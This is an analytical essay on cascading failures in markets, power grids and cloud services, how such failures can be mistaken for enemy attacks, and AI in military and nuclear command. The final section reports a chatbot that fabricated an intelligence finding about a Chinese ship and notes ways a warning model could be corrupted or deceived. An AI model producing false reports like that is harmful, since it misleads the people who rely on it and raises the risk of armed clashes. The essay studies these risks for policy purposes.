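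E-minis traded on one exchange, which could stop everyone at once, whereas shares traded in many places under different rules. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a falling share, some orders went elsewhere. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) records a disagreement over whether this deepened the falls or brought in more buyers. The firms' private pauses also removed buyers one after another, and the most absurd share prices came after the futures had begun to recover. Unlike a shared pause, which can bring buyers together, separate pauses can leave those still trading worse off.

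Within weeks, the SEC was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far. From 2013, another rule blocked trades outside a moving price band. The futures exchange now also has a breaker triggered by rapid price moves, described in CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* (2023). If the price of the leading contract in a group such as share-index futures moves by a set amount within a set time, the exchange pauses the whole group and the related options.

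The record of such measures is mixed. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash*, expected the reforms to help but not to prevent every future flash crash. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, and some funds still traded far below the value of their holdings. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, after it closed the market on two of its first four trading days. Many observers thought investors had hurried to sell before the halt.

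In March 2020, the American market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on four days as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed in an orderly way, but prices kept falling for part of the month because the bad news was real. Breakers therefore seem most useful when buyers are only temporarily missing. It is hard to say how much they help, since nobody can know how prices would have moved without them.

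### What AI could change

The selling program of 2010 followed a fixed rule. More trading firms now use machine learning, and regulators worry that this could make many firms act alike. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from major economies, listed market correlations, cyber risks, weaknesses in models and dependence on outside suppliers among the AI-related vulnerabilities. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react in the same way under stress. The FSB published a study in October 2025 of how authorities could monitor these risks, and Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025) highlights financial firms' reliance on a small number of suppliers.

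Similar reactions are dangerous because every sale needs a buyer, often one who disagrees with the seller about the price. If many funds use models from one supplier, trained on much the same data, those models may respond to a piece of news in the same way. Most of the funds would then try to sell while few wanted to buy. This herding would be a form of common-cause failure.

AI could also make crashes shorter. A program that estimated what a company was worth, rather than following its price, could have bought Accenture shares at one cent and made a large profit while helping the price recover. Whether AI shortens a crash or worsens it depends on whether models disagree during one, and regulators cannot easily check this because firms keep their trading strategies secret. The FSB's list of vulnerabilities is not evidence that herding by AI models has already caused a crash.

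In June 2026 the FSB proposed twelve sound practices for financial firms, covering board responsibilities and the management of AI from development to use (Regulation Tomorrow, *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI*, 2026). It has since finalised them. The practices should help each firm manage its own models, but firms that all manage their models well can still herd, because each sees only its own positions. Only an authority able to compare firms could notice that they are all about to sell.

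Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England, gave more attention to hacking in his letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, released on 31 August (FSB, 2026). He warned that the most advanced AI models could increase cyber risk, and he called for safe release of such models and for firms and their critical suppliers to be able to recover from attacks. He was also concerned about investors' growing use of borrowed money in share and bond markets. Borrowing makes markets more tightly coupled, because a fund that has borrowed heavily may have to sell as soon as prices fall, whatever its managers think the shares are worth.

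### Mistaking a crash for an attack

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency, and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by about 1 per cent within minutes. It recovered soon after the agency and the White House denied the report. Trading programs that scanned the news probably made the fall faster, though human traders could also have reacted to the report.

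A government in a standoff could also make the reverse mistake and take a market crash for an attack by its rival. Suppose share prices collapse in country A while its navy faces country B's around a disputed island. Officials in A ask whether B caused the collapse, because B's hackers might have entered the computers that A's markets depend on, and the collapse hurts A at a convenient time for B. If payments or electricity fail on the same day, the separate faults may look like one coordinated operation. A might then retaliate against B's networks or raise the readiness of its forces in case more attacks follow.

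The flash crash shows how long it can take to establish the facts. Twelve days afterwards, the CFTC and SEC had found no evidence of hacking or terrorism but could not "completely rule out" either. Sarao, a trader in London, was in fact placing fake orders that afternoon. If investigators had found him within an hour, and his account had been in Moscow or Beijing, they would have had a plausible explanation that was probably wrong.

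A crash could also seem to confirm a false report. An official who saw the April 2013 message and then the falling market might have taken them as two independent signs of an attack, even though the message had caused the fall. Software that combines news and market data into one threat score could make this error every time, unless its designers accounted for the effect of news on markets.

There is no well-documented case of a government mistaking a market crash for a rival's attack and putting its forces on alert. The regulators' caution in 2010 is evidence only that the cause was uncertain, since nothing in their findings suggests that American leaders suspected a foreign state. The crash was also over before most officials could have met to discuss it. A longer collapse would give officials more time to become suspicious, but also more time to investigate. A market shock is therefore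 more likely to strengthen leaders' existing suspicions than to create new ones, though this is conjecture.

### The flash-war argument

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, draws a lesson for armed forces from the flash crash. Rival forces, like rival traders, keep their programs secret, so neither side can test how its own will interact with the other's. If both sides let their programs respond to each other at machine speed, a small clash could escalate before people could understand it or intervene. This hypothetical conflict is called a flash war.

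A loop like the one between NATO and Warsaw Pact readiness in 1983 shows what such a conflict would require. One side's software sends 10 drones towards a disputed line after a false detection. The other side's software replies with a fixed multiple of that number, the first side's software replies to the reply, and so on. If the multiple is 0.8, the replies are 8 drones, then 6.4, then 5.12, and the total approaches

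10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50,

or five times the first move. If the multiple is 1.2, the tenth reply is 10 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 62 drones, six times the first move.

| Replies so far | Size of latest reply at 0.8 | Total sent at 0.8 | Size of latest reply at 1.2 | Total sent at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 18 | 12 | 22 |
| 5 | 3 | 37 | 25 | 99 |
| 10 | 1 | 46 | 62 | 322 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 50 | 383 | 2,250 |

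The table does not show how long each reply takes. If each takes six hours, ten replies take two and a half days, and leaders have time to telephone each other or change the rules. At one second each, the tenth reply comes before an officer has finished reading the first alert. Faster replies do not change a multiple of 0.8 into one of 1.2, so fast machines with restrained rules can still settle down. But if the rules are aggressive, nobody has the chance to correct them at that speed.

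The two sides may not know which case they are in. A commander can set software to reply with 80 per cent of what it detects, but if the sensors count each approaching drone one and a half times, the real multiple is 1.2. The selling program of 2010 had a similar flaw, because its owner had tied its selling rate to trading volume, which rose without any increase in real demand.

### Markets have a referee

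The most obvious difference from the market, as Scharre himself recognised, is that nobody can call a time-out in war. The futures exchange could stop every trader at once because all of them depended on its computers, and the share exchanges could cancel the worst trades that evening. Two hostile states have no such authority above them, and no one can undo the sinking of a ship. A pause built into one side's weapons would bind only that side, and its commanders might fear that the other side would take advantage of it.

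Markets also reward people who end a panic. An investor who buys a sound share at half its value makes money and steadies the price. A commander who holds fire in a clash bears the risk that the attack is real, while both sides benefit if war is avoided. This makes restraint in a military crisis harder to find than buyers in a market crash.

War is safer than a market in other ways. A price can halve without anything physical moving, but aircraft, ships and troops need minutes, hours or weeks to reach a fight, and they run out of fuel and ammunition. The twentieth reply in the table would require 383 drones, which someone must already have built, armed and placed within range. A flash war is most plausible where machines are already close together or do not need to travel, as in cyber operations, radar jamming, air defence and drone patrols along a border.

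A clash of that kind might end within minutes. Leaders would then have to decide, from wrecked radars and a burst of fire along the line, whether the enemy had planned it. If they believed so, they might order a deliberate attack in response. That attack could start a much larger war hours after the machines had stopped, even if the first exchange was accidental.

Markets also give people far more chances to learn how automated systems interact. Trading programs interact millions of times a day, and their owners and regulators can change the rules after a failure. Rival automated weapons seldom interact, so their first long encounter might take place during a crisis. No flash war has happened, and the flash crash cannot be used to estimate how likely one is. The crash does make the mechanism credible, because programs that mostly worked as intended produced a large failure.

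Machine learning would make that mechanism harder to find in advance, because a trained model may have no written multiple to inspect. A model that replied at a multiple of 0.8 in exercises might reply at 1.2 in a real standoff.

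## Blackouts and outages in shared infrastructure

Trading firms, hospitals, airports and armed forces depend on the same power grids, and often on the same few software and cloud companies. One fault can therefore stop many unrelated organisations on the same day, and officials may have to judge whether an enemy caused it before engineers know what happened.

### The blackout of August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power, some for four days. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the collapse began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the local grid.

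When a power line shuts off, its load moves at once to other lines, and the extra current heats them and makes them sag. Operators must therefore run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any one line or power plant. After such a loss, they have thirty minutes to make the grid able to survive another, which they can do only if they know about the first.

At 14:14 FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled. The control system still collected correct readings and sent them to neighbouring companies, but operators relied on alarms to pick out the readings that mattered, and nothing alerted them that the alarms had failed. At 14:41 the main server failed and its programs moved automatically to a backup. The alarm program was still stalled when it moved, and the backup failed thirteen minutes later, much as Ariane 5's main and backup computers had failed from the same error. Technicians restarted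 the main server, saw its programs running and assumed they had fixed the problem, without checking with the control room.

FirstEnergy then lost four major lines in an hour:

| Time | Line | Load as a share of its limit | Why it shut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding-Chamberlin | 44% | Contact with a tree |
| 15:32 | Hanna-Juniper | 88% | Contact with a tree |
| 15:41 | Star-South Canton | 93% | Contact with a tree |
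| 16:06 | Sammis-Star | Over 120% | A protective relay mistook the overload for a short circuit |

Officers in NORAD's false alarms checked other sources before dismissing the attack shown on their screens, but FirstEnergy's operators dismissed outside reports when their own screens showed nothing wrong. American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, called twice about a line that had briefly shut off, and FirstEnergy's operator answered that there had been no alarms. Staff at a nuclear plant reported swings in voltage and warned that the plant might soon shut down. One operator thought the trouble was probably "somebody else's problem". At 15:56, after three major lines had failed, FirstEnergy still believed that "AEP must have lost some major stuff".

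A regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator, should have caught the problem. At 12:40 one of its engineers switched off the automatic timer on a program that estimates the state of the grid, so he could correct an error. He went to lunch and forgot to switch it back on. The program's model later also omitted an outage on another company's line, so the coordinator could not fully assess the danger in Ohio until 16:04, two minutes before the fourth line failed.

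The task force calculated that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:06. That was less than 3 per cent of the demand that eventually lost power. After 16:06, events moved too fast for people to intervene. Protective relays disconnect a line when they measure high current and low voltage, which usually mean a short circuit but can also mean an overload. Each disconnection pushed more power onto other lines, whose relays then disconnected them too. Within about seven minutes, 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

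The 2003 blackout was partly a normal accident in Perrow's sense, since two control centres could not monitor the grid properly on the same afternoon for unrelated reasons. But the task force was right to call it preventable. FirstEnergy could legally have cleared the trees, its alarm software had failed before, and several causes closely resembled those of earlier blackouts.

None of the failed software used machine learning, but an AI system that summarised thousands of grid readings for an operator could fail unnoticed in the same way. Its last reassuring summary might stay on the screen after the data behind it stopped updating. One simple protection is to send a regular test signal and sound an alarm when it stops. NORAD's filler messages tested its communication lines in this way, although their format also made the false alarms of 1980 possible.

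### One faulty file on 8.5 million computers

The contractor's bad update in the opening story of states A and B has a close civilian counterpart. CrowdStrike, an American company, sells Falcon, security software that monitors computers for signs of hacking. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early when the computer starts. From there it can monitor almost everything on the computer, but a fault in the kernel can crash the whole machine.

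CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent small data files with rules for spotting new kinds of attack. Customers could not delay these files, and CrowdStrike did not release them in stages. It sent one of these files at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between the 21 inputs defined for a new type of rule and the 20 that Falcon supplied. Earlier rules accepted any value for the twenty-first input, so Falcon never tried to read it. When a later rule required a specific value, Falcon read past the end of its 20-item list into memory it was not allowed to access, and Windows crashed.

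The file had passed several checks, but all of them missed the same mistake. The program that validated new files wrongly assumed that Falcon would supply 21 items. The automated tests during development and the first rules that customers received all accepted any value in the last position, so they never tested the part that later failed. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the earlier successful releases among the reasons the company trusted the new file.

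CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices, according to a Microsoft estimate reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024). PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* reports 3,000 cancelled flights, 11,800 delayed flights, cancelled surgeries and disrupted emergency call centres. Many computers crashed each time they started, before they could download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. It took ten days for about 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations to come back online.

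The outage affected less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. It did so much damage because many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services, as Microsoft noted in a statement quoted by TechTarget. A supplier's market share is therefore a poor guide to how much harm its failure could do.

CrowdStrike has since begun to release such files in stages. If it had first sent this one to 1 per cent of the computers it eventually reached, and waited for the results, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But with staged releases, the remaining computers wait longer for protection against a new attack. A defence ministry might accept that delay in peacetime but skip the stages in a crisis, when it fears hackers most and a mass failure would do the most harm.

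Falcon also contains machine-learning models, but they did not cause the crash. A company that updates an AI model for thousands of customers could still spread a fault just as widely. People might also take longer to notice the fault because, unlike a crashed computer, a model that has begun to misjudge radar images or intercepted messages keeps producing answers. A staged release would catch the fault only if someone checked those answers against the truth at each stage.

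### Safeguards that made outages worse

In October 2025 an outage at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), disrupted Slack, Snapchat and many other services for about fifteen hours. It began in the automated system that kept a database's internet addresses up to date. Amazon ran several copies of the updating program in case one failed. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a slow copy overwrote the current list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left no addresses. Computers could no longer find the database, although it still worked.

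Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours, but other Amazon services that depended on the database had problems into the following afternoon. Automatic health checks made some of these problems worse by wrongly flagging working equipment as faulty and removing it. Engineers eventually turned off the automatic removal so the equipment could return to service. The outage supports Sagan's warning about redundancy, because the extra copies that Amazon ran for safety made the original clash possible.

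Protective equipment also spread the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. It was the first major blackout in Europe caused by excessive voltage, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). Power plants disconnect when voltage rises too far, to avoid damage. Some of the plants that disconnected had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more plants disconnected. Digital Substation reports that the whole cascade took about 90 seconds and that restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

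An expert panel published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, summarises the cause as many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and differences in how plants regulated voltage. Its president told reporters there was "no single cause" (Euronews, 2026). This blackout fits Perrow's theory better than the Ohio one does, though better voltage control might well have prevented it.

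Large data centres, including those that run AI, can now disturb the grid in a similar way. In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused six brief dips in voltage within 82 seconds, and about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand dropped off the grid almost at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets grid standards, found in a January 2025 review that the centres' own equipment had switched them to backup power. Some of that equipment counted the dips, switched over after the third within a minute, and stayed on backup until someone reconnected it by hand.

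Each data centre protected its own computers by disconnecting from the grid, but this suddenly left the grid with too much power, and voltage and frequency rose. Operators kept control that evening. A much larger drop in demand could push voltage high enough to disconnect power plants, as high voltage did in Spain. The danger grows as companies build bigger AI data centres close together, especially if they buy similar equipment and leave it on the same settings. Grid planners have long prepared for power plants that fail suddenly, but have less experience with customers that disconnect all at once.

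### When two networks need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need power, so a fault can pass from the grid to the computer network and back. Perrow thought separate systems might be too loosely connected for failures to spread far between them. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) analyzes what happens when the connections are strong.

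One model of cascading failure has two very large networks whose nodes are linked at random. Each node has exactly one partner in the other network, and neither partner can work without the other. The model also assumes that a node fails if it is cut off from its network's main connected cluster. When some nodes are removed from the first network, their partners fail, which breaks the second network into pieces. The nodes stranded outside the second network's main cluster then fail too, along with their partners in the first network. The process repeats until no more nodes fail.

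For a single network, let k be the average number of links per node, p the share of nodes left after the first loss, and S the share of those survivors that belong to the main cluster. Then

S = 1 − e^(−k × p × S).

A network has a main cluster only if the fraction of its nodes still working is greater than 1 divided by the number of links per node. With four links per node, the threshold is 25 per cent, so the main cluster disappears only after 75 per cent of the nodes have failed.

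When two such networks depend on each other, a node has to pass the same test twice, and the equation becomes

S = 1 − e^(−k × p × S²).

Here S is the chance of passing the test in one network, so the share of all nodes still working at the end is p × S². A main cluster now survives only if p is greater than 2.4554 ÷ k, where k is the average number of links per node. With four links per node, the threshold is about 61 per cent, so losing 39 per cent of nodes is enough to destroy both networks.

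The squared term also makes the collapse abrupt. When S is small, S² is much smaller, so a small working cluster cannot sustain itself. At the critical point, about 31 per cent of the nodes in each network still work, but with a slightly larger initial loss none do. In a single network, the main cluster instead shrinks gradually to nothing. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) also describes this contrast.

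The steps of the cascade show how misleading the early stages can be:

| Step | Nodes still working after an initial loss of 35% | Nodes still working after an initial loss of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 65% | 60% |
| 1 | 59% | 53% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% |
| 5 | 47% | 34% |
| 10 | 46% | 27% |
| 13 | 46% | 18% |
| 14 | 46% | 11% |
| 15 | 46% | 0% |

In a single network, the failures would stop at step 1 in both columns. With two networks, a slightly larger initial loss means losing all of the nodes instead of about half. The damage in the right-hand column slows between steps 5 and 10, so an operator might think the worst was over just before everything failed.

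Buldyrev and colleagues also found that the same design can make a single network robust but a pair of interdependent networks fragile. A single network with a few highly connected hubs withstands random failures well, because most failures hit unimportant nodes. In a pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network, and it fails when that node does.

Real systems differ from the model in several ways, most of which make them safer:

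- Many nodes have backups. When FirstEnergy's control centre lost grid power at 15:41, it switched to an emergency supply.
- Small groups can survive alone. In 2003 some areas cut off from the main grid kept their power because local plants could meet local demand.
- Dependence is usually partial. Parshani, Buldyrev and a colleague found in later work, cited in *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (2017), that weaker coupling can make the collapse gradual again.
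- People can repair faults or cut demand while a slow cascade is still under way.

However, the model is too optimistic in one respect. Its nodes carry no load, so the loss of one does not overload the others. In the 2003 blackout, which affected only part of the eastern North American grid, the fast cascade began when the number of failed lines and transformers was less than a thousandth of the roughly 55,000 in a computer model of the whole grid that year. The 39 per cent figure therefore does not show how much damage a real grid can take.

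The cases from 2003 to 2025 give little evidence of failures passing back and forth between systems many times, as they do in the model. In Ohio, a computer fault left operators unable to monitor the grid, which then failed, but the blackout did not need further computer failures to spread. The model is most useful as a reason to look for systems that depend on each other, such as a power company that needs the cloud to restart the grid and a cloud provider that needs the grid to restart its computers. Batteries, manual controls or a separate radio link can break such a loop at fairly low cost.

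### How long it took to rule out an attack

Investigators had several reasons to suspect that the August 2003 blackout was an attack, though none turned out to be connected to it. In late July, the American and Canadian governments had warned energy companies that al-Qaeda might try to blow up power plants. A computer worm called Blaster had been spreading since 11 August, and another worm had disabled monitoring computers at one of FirstEnergy's nuclear plants in January. On 18 August, a newspaper published a statement attributed to al-Qaeda that claimed responsibility. An FBI official told Congress on 4 September that the claim appeared to be "no more than wishful thinking".

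| Failure | First statements about an attack | Full technical explanation |
|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 2003 | President Bush ruled out terrorism that evening, and the FBI reported no evidence of it after three weeks | Nearly 8 months |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | The company denied an attack within hours | 18 days |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Spain's grid operator ruled out an intrusion into its own systems the next day, and the government found no sign of a cyberattack after seven weeks | Nearly 11 months |
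| Amazon cloud, 2025 | The company blamed an address fault within hours | A few days |

How quickly investigators found the cause depended largely on who held the evidence. CrowdStrike had written the faulty file and could study it at once. Grid failures involve many companies, and engineers have to align thousands of records to within a fraction of a second. On the day of the 2003 blackout, Canadian officials blamed lightning and then a fire at an American power plant, neither of which had occurred. The two countries are close allies, and the mistake did no lasting harm.

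Early denials of an attack also depend on trust. About eleven hours after the faulty release, CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024), an alert from the American government's cybersecurity agency, reported no malicious activity, but the agency was relaying what CrowdStrike had told it. The company was right, but if hackers had secretly planted the fault, it might at first have given the same answer in good faith. Criminals did exploit the confusion over the following days, as a later CISA update noted, so investigators had to separate real attacks from the accident.

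Even a careful inquiry may not convince a suspicious government. The investigators in 2003 decided that they did not need to examine router and firewall logs because they already had a complete innocent explanation. That was reasonable, but a rival accused of sabotage, or a hawkish adviser at home, could point to the missing check. The European panel was better structured for settling disputes, because its 49 members included regulators and its chairs came from two grid operators outside the affected area. However, its report took eleven months, and leaders in a crisis cannot wait that long.

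### Armed forces on civilian networks

Armed forces depend heavily on these civilian systems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, reported in 2009 that 31 of the Pentagon's 34 most critical assets relied on commercial grids as their main source of electricity. Bases have generators, but a long blackout would strain their fuel supplies. In 2022 the Pentagon signed cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The military parts of these clouds are partly separate from the public ones, but outsiders cannot easily tell which software, staff or suppliers they share.

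A failure can also hinder the people who are meant to respond to it. In 2003 Canada's nuclear safety regulator could not immediately open its emergency centre because its headquarters had lost power. A defence ministry that lost its normal communications in the same way might have to judge a rival's intentions with less information than usual.

Shared networks can also carry the effects of an attack to countries outside the war. In February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems on a commercial network that Ukrainian forces used. The attack also cut the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, a member of NATO. Western governments did not publicly blame Russia until May. The German damage was probably unintended, but side effects like this could cause inadvertent escalation between nuclear-armed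 states.

Cloud data centres became targets in the 2026 Iran war. On 1 March, Amazon reported that "objects" had struck one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. It later said that drones had directly hit two of its sites there and that a strike near one in Bahrain had caused damage. Cloud companies use separate sites so that a fire or power cut at one does not stop the others, but attackers can deliberately hit several. The cause was soon clear because Iran was openly firing drones and missiles at the region. A fire at the same data centre before the war would have been much harder to interpret.

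### Intrusions that make accidents look like attacks

In February 2024, American agencies and their allies warned that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. Microsoft calls the group Volt Typhoon. The agencies found that it had kept access to some victims for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt services in a major crisis or war, because many of the targets had little value for spying. China denies responsibility. The group mostly uses tools already on a victim's computers, which makes its activity hard to distinguish from a system administrator's.

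Suppose a blackout hits a region with important naval bases during a standoff over Taiwan. Before examining any computers, American officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that China caused it. Investigators then find Chinese hackers in the power company's network. How much this should change the officials' minds depends on how common such intrusions are. If China did cause the blackout, investigators would almost certainly find an intrusion. If the blackout was an accident, they would find one only as often as in any other power company:

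| Share of power companies with a Chinese intrusion | Chance that China caused the blackout, once investigators find one |
|---|---|
| 2% | 85% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that nothing else links the intrusion to the failure. The example shows that an intrusion is weaker evidence that the rival caused a blackout when the rival has broken into more companies. Officials under pressure could easily draw the opposite conclusion and treat a long list of intrusions as proof of a coordinated attack. To avoid this mistake, they need to know how many companies have intruders but no blackout, which requires searching working networks before a crisis. Logs that intruders cannot alter would also help, because they could show whether anyone used the intruders' access shortly before the power failed.

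AI could help investigators search those logs and match records from many companies, and might cut the work after a blackout from months to days. It could also make matters worse if a program trained mostly on past attacks links an unexplained failure to the closest-matching known hacker group. An official would do better with a list of possible causes, including faulty updates and overgrown trees, and the evidence for and against each.

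Hidden access to a rival's infrastructure also endangers the state that holds it. Beijing may see such access as a way to deter Washington or to slow its forces in a war, and American hackers presumably have some access to Chinese infrastructure. If the rival's grid fails by accident during a crisis, the intruding state may find it almost impossible to show that it did nothing, because the best proof would reveal which systems its hackers are in and what they did there.

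## Artificial intelligence in military and nuclear command

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false and came from an AI chatbot, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. This is probably the clearest public case so far of a modern AI model raising the risk of a clash between two nuclear powers.

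Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like normal analysis. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence and found the error.

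CNN relied on four unnamed people, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". That may be an overstatement, because human analysts once made a similar mistake and no fighting followed. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly concluded that a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, was taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The ship waited near the Gulf for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China protested angrily but did nothing more. Still, an armed boarding during a war could go wrong more easily than an agreed inspection in port.

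The check that worked in 2026 had also worked at NORAD in 1979, when officers compared the alarming picture with the data behind it. AI had made that check easier to skip, because one analyst could quickly produce both a wrong conclusion and a polished report of it.

### What is in use and what is planned

In command posts, armed forces mostly use AI in decision-support systems, software that sorts information or recommends actions to a human who decides. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that the Pentagon is concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat". Nuclear work continues in areas such as defending command networks against hackers.

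Non-nuclear use of AI was already extensive in the Iran war. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, helping American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in that period. In late February an American missile hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that an analyst's note had been overlooked and that separate computer systems did not exchange data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates were based on outdated intelligence. So far the cause looks more like poor handling of records than a model error, but picking targets this quickly leaves less time to notice that a record is out of date.

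The models can also change during a conflict. American forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. After a dispute with Anthropic, the administration said it would take six months to phase Claude out, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, and the Pentagon made deals to use models from OpenAI and xAI in classified settings. Officers who had learned when to distrust one model would have to learn this again for another.

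The Pentagon plans to use AI more extensively than it does now. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force, covering everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. An older project, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, aims to connect the sensors and commanders of all the services. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that AI's main role in the project is to make sense of incoming data. One of the project's five lines of work is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. In 2025, however, government auditors were still recommending that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide investment and measure progress, so the connected network is far from finished.

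In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes existing American missile warning systems as semi-automated and says AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. This is a possible use of AI during the current modernisation of nuclear command, not a deployed one.

Russia has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. In 2018, President Vladimir Putin described a nuclear-armed underwater drone, now called Poseidon, and in October 2025 he announced a test of it. Horowitz (2026), a political scientist and former Pentagon official, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that it is disputed how close Poseidon is to deployment. Russian sources have also discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers.

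Chinese strategists write about "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI supports every kind of operation, and the Pentagon believes that China is developing the ability to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack. There is little public evidence of AI in Chinese nuclear command. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, but outsiders know too little about Chinese or Russian systems to say what their software does.

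### False detection

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) treats the gap between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions.

Horowitz adds that someone could deliberately cause a false detection by feeding a warning model misleading signals, corrupting its training data or hacking it. The attacker could also be a third party. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, describes one that hacks a state's nuclear command network while posing as someone else. The state mistakes the intrusion for preparation for a first strike and responds against the wrong country. A terrorist group or a small state could turn two larger powers against each other this way, though breaking into such a network would take great skill.

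Officials can also misinterpret what AI has correctly detected. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a hypothetical military exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move. A worried official reads this as possible preparation for an attack. The launchers could equally be moving to safety, and a more accurate detector would not show which explanation was right.

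### Less time and more reports

Armed forces want AI partly so they can act before an opponent does. Horowitz argues that this pressure for speed could affect nuclear forces even if those forces use no AI. A government that expects to lose a conventional war within hours may fear it will have no time to make a reasoned nuclear decision. It might then adopt launch on warning, or give lower commanders advance authority to fire. Horowitz also cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgment and slower deliberation, since people in a hurry rely more on intuition.

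AI can also shorten the time for each decision by increasing the number of things to decide. Suppose that a small team of analysts writes ten reports a day, of which 5 per cent are wrong, and that a senior officer catches 90 per cent of the errors. AI then raises the output to 200 reports a day and cuts the error rate to 1 per cent. In an eight-hour shift, the officer used to have 48 minutes for each report and now has less than two and a half:

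| | Reports a day | Share that are wrong | Errors the officer catches | False reports that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 10 | 5% | 90% | 1 every 20 days |
| With AI, if review stays as good | 200 | 1% | 90% | 1 every 5 days |
| With AI and hurried review | 200 | 1% | 50% | 1 every day |

The force receives about twenty times as many true reports, which is a gain, but it also receives twenty times as many false ones, even though the AI is five times more accurate than the analysts. If a false report about a rival's ship can lead the force to launch aircraft, the number of false reports matters more than the error rate.

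Paul Slovic, a psychologist, and Herbert Lin, a specialist in technology and security policy, worry about how this flood affects leaders who already struggle to grasp what nuclear war would mean. They describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered an imaginary ground war with Iran. The United States could win the war, but a nuclear strike on a city would end it sooner and save American soldiers. Of the participants told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to continuing the ground war. Support was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6 per cent, among those told it would kill 2 million.

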